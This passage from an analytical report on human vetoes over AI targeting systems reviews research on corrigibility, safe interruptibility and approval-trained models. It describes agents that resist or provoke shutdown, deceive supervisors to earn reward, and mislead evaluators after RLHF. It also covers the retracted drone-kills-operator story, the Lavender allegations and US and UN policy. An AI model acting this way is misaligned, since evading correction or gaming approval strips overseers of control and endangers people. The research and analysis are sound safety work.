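*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how well this works for an agent with a shutdown button. It proves that the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent shutdown if shutdown gives it too little utility, and to cause shutdown if shutdown gives it too much. Indifference balances these incentives, so the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and until then behaves exactly as if nobody ever will.

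That behaviour creates new problems because the agent will not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep the button working. In their example, an agent that writes software for construction machinery has no reason to make the machines obey a stop command. A loitering-munition planner with such an objective would not choose a slightly longer route to preserve the radio link that carries the abort command.

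The agent may also use the button to avoid a low score. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a shutdown is 10, and the compensation raises the score after a shutdown to 10 as well. A weapon designer could make a similar mistake by setting the credit for a veto at the average score of the shots that went ahead. A planner that could provoke a veto whenever a shot was about to miss would then get the score for a hit every time.

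It also matters when the designer calculates the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the compensation equals the value the machine would expect after reaching a place where people can stop it, the machine may still gain by avoiding that place. A planner could therefore choose shots that never appear on the operator's screen.

A later method, causal indifference, has the agent prepare for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it receives. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that this gives the agent a reason to keep the stop command working, but still none to inform the person who gives it. This is a serious gap when the operator has only seconds to veto, because an uninformed operator will usually let the time run out.

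### Learning when people override the machine

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn that interruptions reduce its reward, even if nobody wrote that into its objective. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. Because of these interruptions, trips outside earn roughly 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outside work more important.

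Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that one common method, Q-learning, has this property, while another, Sarsa, needs a small change. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action will follow it. Sarsa uses the action that did follow, even if a person imposed it, so reward lost to interruptions lowers its estimates.

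Safe interruptibility has two conditions that would be hard to meet in a weapon. First, the stop command must sometimes fail during learning so that the machine still explores enough, although the command's reliability approaches 100% over time. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but not with live missiles. Second, the designer must have chosen the right reward. Safe interruptibility discards the evidence about the target that the off-switch game draws from a veto, so a planner trained this way with the wrong reward could propose the same friendly aircraft after a hundred vetoes.

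*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares learning methods in a small test with a supervisor. The agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one point more in each. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

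| Method | What it learned | Usual reward | Disabled its off switch in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose reality, try to cheat and get caught | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa (learns from the action it would have chosen) | The same | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa (learns from the action that took place) | Stay in the simulation and cheat there | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies (keep whatever raises total reward) | Behave in the simulation and cheat in reality | 3 | Yes |

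Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The agent that deceived the supervisor scored highest. Langlois and Everitt consider the lowest-scoring agents arguably preferable, because their open attempts to cheat make the faulty reward obvious. For a weapon, this advantage depends on the operator catching every bad proposal in time, since the machine will keep making them.

Ignoring overrides has another drawback. In a further test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those trained with the methods that disabled the switch avoided it. A weapon that learned to ignore every change to its commands might likewise fail to avoid jamming or damage. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes get the right response to both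 damage and overrides by treating damage as part of the environment and human overrides as something separate.

These results come from tiny artificial worlds and don't show how a large modern system would respond to a veto. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) reports that some frontier language models have occasionally resisted shutdown in simple tests.

### The drone that was said to attack its operator

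The best-known story about a weapon avoiding a veto describes a simulation that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023 (dates from PolitiFact), Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human gave the final go or no-go. According to the society's report, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, the no-go decisions kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

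Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running such a simulation. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), could not establish where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence of how a real drone behaves.

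The story's logic is only partly sound. If hits earn points, a no-go does deprive the drone of points, and a penalty for attacking the operator does leave it other ways to avoid the order. Soares and colleagues give a similar reason for not relying on penalties. But if the drone needed a "go" before it could fire, killing the operator would have left it unable to fire. The story makes sense only if silence counted as permission to fire, or if the drone could change its own rules, a possibility that The War Zone raises.

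The drone would also need to be able to target the operator or the tower. A planner that controls only the timing of its proposals can't attack anyone, but it can still leave the operator little time to veto them.

### Putting notice ahead of the score

A designer can avoid assigning a value to vetoes by making notice a condition that the planner must meet before it maximises anything else. In the earlier example, a planner that must give full notice scores 6.3 and can no longer choose the option worth 7.6.

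Carey and Everitt propose three conditions for shutdown. The machine must obey a request to stop. It must ensure that the person asks it to stop whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better. It must also ensure that stopping does no harm, so that it can't escape a veto by becoming indispensable. A planner that waited until its shot was the only way to save the ship would break the third condition, because vetoing the shot would mean letting the ship be hit.

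They acknowledge that two of the conditions depend on what the person truly values, which the machine would have to know. A minimum notice of 12 seconds is a crude substitute, but engineers can measure it. This minimum needs an exception or a default for cases like the faster missile in the earlier worked example, which left only 7.4 seconds.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts the priority inside the objective. It proves that a small set of utilities can make an agent accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning no gain on a lower-ranked value can make up for a loss on a higher one. If notice ranked above hits in this way, 6.3 would beat 7.6. The designer would have to cap how much notice counts, or the planner would keep waiting for the operator until the missile hit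 the ship.

*The Oversight Game* addresses when to use human oversight if there isn't enough for every decision. A crew facing several tracks has this problem, and a rule that requires full notice for each track could use up the attention needed for the most doubtful one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should ever encourage people to stop it. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out any incentive to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the machine's actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right for a weapon, since a planner that points out a doubtful IFF reading makes a veto more likely for a good reason. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes much further and discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. It warns that such a system might first create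 other powerful systems to make sure it had succeeded.

A minimum notice doesn't guarantee that the notice is useful. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a possible override is an obstacle for a capable agent that treats its goal as settled, whatever that goal is. Even a benevolent goal leaves an incentive to weaken the veto, because the agent can make people less likely to use a veto without harming anyone. Clark limits the argument to agents that see no value in being corrected, and claims only that they have this incentive, not that they will act on it. A planner with that incentive could give the operator all 12 seconds but use a display that makes refusal unlikely, as a system trained on approvals might.

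## What goes wrong when a targeting system is judged by how often people agree?

Judging a targeting system by how often people agree with it favors targets that are likely to be approved, because a bad target that looks convincing counts as a success. Engineers could cause this by training a model on operators' decisions. Commanders could cause it without any machine learning, by counting the targets their staff approve or the time they save.

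### Approval is a poor training label

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, including 100 bad ones that nobody should attack. Operators approve 98% of the good targets and 90% of the bad ones, which could happen if most proposals are right and checking takes time.

| | Good targets | Bad targets | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Approved | 882 | 90 | 9.3% |
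| Refused | 18 | 10 | 36% |

The operators' review barely lowers the share of bad targets. A model trained to treat every approved target as a good example would repeat nearly all of the original mistakes. The refusals would mislead it too, since 18 of the 28 refused targets were good. If the operators have only a veto, approval is an even less reliable label, because targets nobody looked at also count as approved.

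The approval rate also gives the system little reason to become more accurate:

| Change to the system | Approval rate | Share of approved targets that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Half as many bad targets | 97.6% | 4.6% |
| No bad targets | 98.0% | 0% |
| Operators approve 99% of everything | 99.0% | 10% |
| The same, with twice as many bad targets | 99.0% | 20% |

Removing every bad target raises the approval rate by less than one percentage point. A more persuasive, one-sided display could raise it by almost two points, even if the share of bad targets doubled. Accuracy would affect the approval rate much more if operators were careful. If they approved 95% of good targets and 5% of bad ones, removing the bad targets would raise the rate from 86% to 95%.

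Real outcomes would make better labels, but they are often unknown for refused targets. If an officer refuses to bomb a house, the army may never find out who was inside, so it can't tell the 18 good targets from the 10 bad ones. Outcomes can be unclear for approved targets too, since a camera may show that a bomb hit the house but not whether anyone inside was a fighter. Air defence is easier in this respect, because a friendly aircraft that the crew spares usually lands, and a real missile that it doesn't shoot down usually hits something. But a system that learned only from completed shots would still learn little about the kinds of target its operators refuse.

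### Evidence from language models

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made answers better or only more convincing. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

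After the training, the judges approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The judges approved 65% of wrong answers about the texts, up from 41%, and a second version of the training gave a similar rise. For wrong programs, approval rose from 30% to 48%. The judges spent as much time as before or slightly more. The trained models were better at inventing or selecting evidence, and at writing wrong programs that passed the judges' simple tests. Models trained on whether answers were actually correct misled people far less often.

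These results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the texts. When they fixed this in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened texts, although accuracy barely improved. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

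The faulty set-up may be unrealistic for a chatbot, but it resembles a targeting office where staff see the machine's recommendation and not the raw intelligence. If the machine can't work out the right answer and the reviewer can't check its answer, the machine can only be rewarded for making a convincing case.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found the same kind of behaviour in simulated shopping, by testing an assistant before and after training on customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Measurements of the assistant's internal estimates suggested that training had mostly made its claims less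 faithful to those estimates, rather than making the estimates less accurate. Another language model supplied the satisfaction ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real customers would have rewarded these claims.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training increases a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In its idealised form, the training changes the probability of each answer like this:

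new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how strongly the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward) than corrections. When β is small, this depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

The same formula can describe a targeting display. Suppose the system uses one-sided displays 10% of the time, and they always earn one point more than balanced ones. Training with β = 1 raises the share of one-sided displays to 23%, and stronger training with β = 3 raises it to 69%. If the system started with only 0.1% one-sided displays, β = 3 would raise the share to just 2%. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that a model with a firm initial answer changes little. In their experiments, differences in reward between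 agreement and correction were common.

Approval training might also make questioning the machine less useful. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merely asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4% to 11% of cases. The paper suggests that the models had learned to treat a human challenge as a sign of error, but this is unconfirmed because the models could not be inspected. A system with this habit might withdraw a correct missile warning because an operator questioned it.

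No public source shows a fielded weapon learning to seek approval. In the experiments, language models produced text that people had minutes to read, so the results offer little evidence about how large the effect would be for operators using a radar display.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

An organisation can reward people for approving targets even if its software learns nothing from their approvals. The most prominent alleged example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published the allegations on 3 April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers.

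According to +972's *‘Lavender’*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. In the report's account, quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence, and one source said staff usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. Ynetnews reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample put its accuracy at 90%.

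At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 60 times as long. But checking whether the target is a man wouldn't catch a male civilian whom the system had mistaken for a fighter. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because the list doesn't show whom the army attacked.

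Commanders could use the sample to estimate how many people on the list were wrongly marked, but not to identify them, so it doesn't replace checking each person. Similarly, a surgeon can't decide whether to operate on a particular patient just from knowing that 90% of the hospital's diagnoses are right.

Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays interviews from The Guardian, quotes one source saying that superiors constantly told them to "bring us more targets". Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Another source said he had added nothing except a "stamp of approval", which had saved a lot of time. If these accounts are right, the army itself created the time pressure on these officers, unlike the pressure on a ship's crew with a missile seconds away.

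The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, the IDF also called the figures in the +972 report baseless.

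Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly consistent. The directives could require an independent examination while busy staff spent 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict over whether the software predicted who was a fighter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Similar accounts from several insiders are meaningful evidence, but they all reached the public through the same reporting, and nobody has published logs showing how long the checks took.

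The Cove argues that the structural problem remains whether the error rate was 10% or 1% and whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700. An army using such a system should have a clear procedure whatever the figures are, but they do affect how much harm the system could do. A 10% error rate on 37,000 names implies 3,700 wrongly marked people, while a 1% error rate on 3,700 names implies 37.

### Counting targets and measuring speed

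The IDF has also credited a different AI system, the Gospel, with helping it find targets quickly. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is more than 300 a day since the war began. The IDF said the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties, but the number of targets struck doesn't show that it did. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and approving their output faster wouldn't correct the data.

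Claims about the speed of American targeting software need the same caution. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, became a formal program of record in March 2026. The CSIS paper on autonomy argues that the side with better software for directing its forces wins more engagements and wins them faster. The paper gives no figures for how much time Maven saves or how many of its proposed targets are wrong.

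Judging whether the system was an improvement would require both the number of reviews and the number of wrong approvals. Suppose software lets an officer review 60 targets an hour instead of 20, and 10% of the targets are bad in both cases. The officer catches 60% of the bad ones with three minutes for each target, but only 10% with one minute. Wrong approvals then rise from 0.8 an hour to 5.4. A report that counted only reviews would show a threefold improvement, even though wrong approvals had risen almost sevenfold.

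In January 2026, the Pentagon made speed an explicit goal of its AI strategy. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the strategy uses the phrase "speed wins" and requires monthly figures on deployment velocity and operational cycle time for seven leading projects. One of these projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning to execution.

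These measures don't count approved targets. Deployment velocity presumably means how quickly software reaches its users, which need not affect how long an officer spends on a target. Operational cycle time is more worrying because it could include the human check in a targeting system. A project could then improve its monthly figure by shortening the check, and Holland & Knight's summary mentions no error rate that would show any resulting increase in mistakes.

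The strategy also calls for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A sample showing 90% accuracy for one model might not apply to its replacement, and operators would have to relearn where the system tends to fail.

Pressure from commanders could also spoil the training data. If a quota led the operators in the first example to approve 98% of bad targets as well as 98% of good ones, their decisions would contain no information about which targets were good. A model trained on those decisions could learn only what the operators had approved under pressure.

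### Better measures than approval

One alternative is to have the system state a probability that each target is valid and then score it against what investigators find. The Brier score, a common formula, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a valid target and 0 for an invalid one. Lower scores are better. If 70% of the targets are valid, a system that gives each a 95% probability averages:

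0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27

If the system gave 70%, its score would average 0.21, so overstating its confidence makes its score worse even if every operator believes it. This depends on the formula, because some scoring schemes reward false confidence. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged their judges from answering "50%" and warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

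Scoring requires knowing whether the nominated targets were valid, including the ones operators refused. An army could investigate a random sample of all nominations, using intelligence that neither the system nor the operator had. If 20 out of 200 nominations turned out to be bad, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 14%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the review isn't working, though some cases would remain unresolved. Testers can avoid unresolved cases by planting false targets, because they already know which ones are false.

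Simulated outcomes could also help with training. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw the likely consequences of a shopping decision before they rated the assistant's advice. The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained with either immediate or delayed ratings. The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, but 64% of purchases led to regret when the assistant was trained with immediate ratings, against 23% when it was trained with delayed ones. People who bought nothing learned no outcome, much as an army may learn nothing about a target it refuses to strike. A targeting simulator could show what would have followed a refusal because its designers decide who is a fighter, but the training would help only if the simulated cases resembled real ones.

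Rewarding operators for correct vetoes would counter the pressure to agree, but wrong vetoes also need a penalty. Without one, an operator who gained a point for each correct veto could veto all 1,000 targets in the first example and earn 100 points.

A second reviewer adds little if both approve almost everything. If two operators from the first example reviewed each target independently and both had to agree, 8.6% of the approved targets would still be bad. A single operator who approved only 20% of the bad targets would reduce that share to 2.2%. Two tired reviewers on the same shift may also not be independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem.

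The Cove proposes requiring a second authority for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. It also proposes recording the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made after each strike. That record would let reviewers outside the targeting team look for repeated mistakes, provided they also saw some of the refused targets.

A system can learn to win approval over several steps. For example, it might first discard images that cast doubt on a target and then present the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the first step because it makes approval more likely at the second. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), instead rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be.

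In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. It scored lower on its own tests when trained with MONA, but wrote much better programs. But the cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes.

Designers who combined MONA with outcome scores couldn't reward an early step because the later strike succeeded, since that would bring back the incentive MONA removes. Investigators could still use outcomes to audit the system, as long as the results didn't become rewards for earlier steps.

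MONA also can't stop a system from misleading the operator within a single display, because showing only the most persuasive image can still earn immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the method may prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because the risks are still limited, but that reasoning suits chatbots better than targeting systems, whose mistakes can kill people.

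## What do current rules require of a veto?

Current rules require little of a veto. The main American rule on autonomous weapons doesn't require every weapon to have one, and it sets no minimum time for operators to use a veto when they have one. The United States was due to revise this rule by September 2026. Bills in Congress would go further, and diplomats at the United Nations have agreed to keep drafting an international text, but none of these efforts has yet set a minimum time.

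### Judgment, limits and displays

The American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which its glossary does not define. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Service adds that judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

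The directive includes the veto in its definition of an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, its term for a weapon with a human on the loop. Such a weapon must be designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if it malfunctions. The definition therefore sets the deadline for the veto by damage rather than by time. Suppose a ship's system fires at a friendly jet seven seconds after showing its plan. The operator needs 11 seconds to intervene, so they are too late to save that jet but stop the system before it fires at another. Whether the system meets the definition depends on whether losing one jet is "unacceptable", which the directive doesn't specify.

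The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to setting a default for when the operator doesn't respond, and that default is not to continue. Engineers could test this requirement once someone had chosen the time frame and area, but the directive leaves those choices to the weapon's users or designers.

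The directive sets no default for a weapon that is still within its limits, and many mistaken shots happen under those conditions. The shot at the Tornado was one example. The crew meant to engage what the computer had labelled a missile, so this provision would not have made the system stop and request confirmation.

It is also unclear how long an operator's choice of target remains valid. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

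The rules on displays are more concrete. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will handle. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might have saved Nathan White by showing that the batteries were in automatic mode.

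However, these rules mostly concern the state of the weapon, and an operator also needs evidence about the target. A display could comply without showing whether an aircraft was climbing, which was hard to see on the Vincennes. It could also comply while showing only the most persuasive image of a target. The rules also set no minimum time between displaying a planned shot and firing it.

### The exemption for fast defence

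Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The second review includes checking that the displays, training and procedures have proved adequate for people to exercise judgment. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they are meant to engage equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers systems that defend uncrewed vehicles.

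A veto is hardest to use in these conditions, so the extra review doesn't apply to some of the systems whose vetoes most need checking.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defends the exemption by arguing that such defences have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's rules on testing, legal review and displays. But long service is weak evidence that operators can catch a system's mistakes. Patriot had been in the field for 19 years when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

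The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of each waiver. Outsiders have had little chance to see how reviewers interpret "appropriate" judgment, because officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

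### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

People in and around the Pentagon often describe the directive as if it required a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that a revision might keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems".

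Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, argues that it doesn't require a human in the loop. The phrase doesn't appear in the directive, and he says the omission was intentional. The text supports him, since it sets out how officials can approve these weapons and bans none of them.

The directive doesn't always require a veto either. Horowitz imagines a future missile that a pilot launches where radio contact is impossible. It switches on its seeker, finds a target using image recognition and attacks, and nobody can overrule it after launch. He thinks the attack still involves human judgment, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. He compares the missile to existing radar-guided ones, except that its seeker is smarter.

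The comparison is fair in one respect, since crews can't call back many existing missiles after launch. But a pilot who fires a missile at a particular aircraft has already assessed that aircraft, while the imagined missile would select a target from whatever it detected. The decision to launch would have to replace a later veto entirely. That might be reasonable over a small area that someone has just checked for friendly aircraft, but much less so over a large one.

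Horowitz is a good source on what the drafters intended, though he also wants the military to adopt autonomy faster and thinks that myths about the directive are holding it back. The armed forces can choose to be stricter than the directive. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive says the operator must make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. In practice, then, the drone needs approval to attack, although it could apparently carry out the whole mission alone.

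### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before then. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update.

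The 2023 directive is the latest public version, but the Pentagon could have changed the policy since then without publishing the new version. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

The memorandum itself gives little idea of what the update would mean for a veto. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Shutting down a battery after it has hit a friendly jet would count as corrective action, so the definition requires less than the ability to stop a shot.

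Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American and allied forces and asked what would happen if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

### The bills in Congress

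Congress could enact stronger requirements. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. Read literally, these requirements would rule out Horowitz's missile, unless the decision to launch it counts as intervention.

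The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version appeared to have become law by early December. Several senators introduced separate bills. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act*, or HALO Act, has some of the most detailed requirements for operators. The table compares the HALO Act with the directive and the Senate committee's draft.

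| | Time | Information | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | A time frame that matches the commander's and operator's intentions | A clear display of the system's status | Outside its limits, the weapon stops or asks the operator |
| Senate defence bill | No known minimum for a veto | Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | A fail-safe that allows manual control |
| HALO Act | A designated time frame, and feedback in "real time or near-real time" | The system's status, including the quality of its data | Outside its limits, the weapon stops until people have evaluated the problem |

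The requirement to show the quality of the data could be especially useful for a veto, since with it the Gettysburg's watch team might have seen that their IFF was failing. But the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) applies only to weapons that use AI to choose, recommend or engage targets, or to plan the use of force, and the written rules that control an Aegis ship might not count as AI.

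The HALO Act also bars uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators from selecting and attacking anything an operator has not already selected. This is clearer than the 2023 directive, which treats jamming and poor communications as possible causes of failure but has no separate rule for a lost link. However, the bill's wording seems to let operators select a whole class of targets in advance, so choosing "enemy radars" before launch might satisfy the rule.

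The most useful part of the Senate committee's draft may be a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported the shots they stopped as well as those they didn't, the database might supply the missing figures on how often crews correctly reject a false track. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

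### The United Nations talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

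Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Member states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news site's report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference therefore set no standard for a veto, and any standard the experts write may be voluntary.

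CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them.

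### Does a veto count as meaningful human control?

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has focused on what a weapon attacks as well as who controls it. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Adding a veto wouldn't exempt a weapon from such a ban under the American definitions, which count operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. The ban wouldn't affect most air defence, since it targets missiles and aircraft.

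For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and that operators be able to intervene in time. A treaty could make the limits on duration and area measurable by giving figures for them, but the phrase "in time" is no more exact than "appropriate".

Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", and The Cove reports that 42 states supported the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. On a strict reading, a veto alone doesn't meet this standard. Bode and Watts's conditions on understanding and scrutiny, described earlier, require more than a veto, and the Tornado case supports them. These conditions would still need a pass mark, such as a minimum share of planted false targets that operators must catch.

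The American government rejects the phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The United States has also argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.

The American objection is a good one if "meaningful control" means a usable veto over every shot. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode would not meet that standard, and banning the mode could leave sailors without their last defence against a missile. But the objection would not apply to a measurable rule limiting where and for how long a crew may use the mode, because people have time to make that decision. The directive already requires such limits but doesn't set them, and the ICRC wants them too.

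The choice of phrase may therefore matter less than the figures that go with it. Britain already uses both kinds of wording. The Cove reports that one defence policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while a related document refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

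## How can a veto be kept usable, and how can it be tested?

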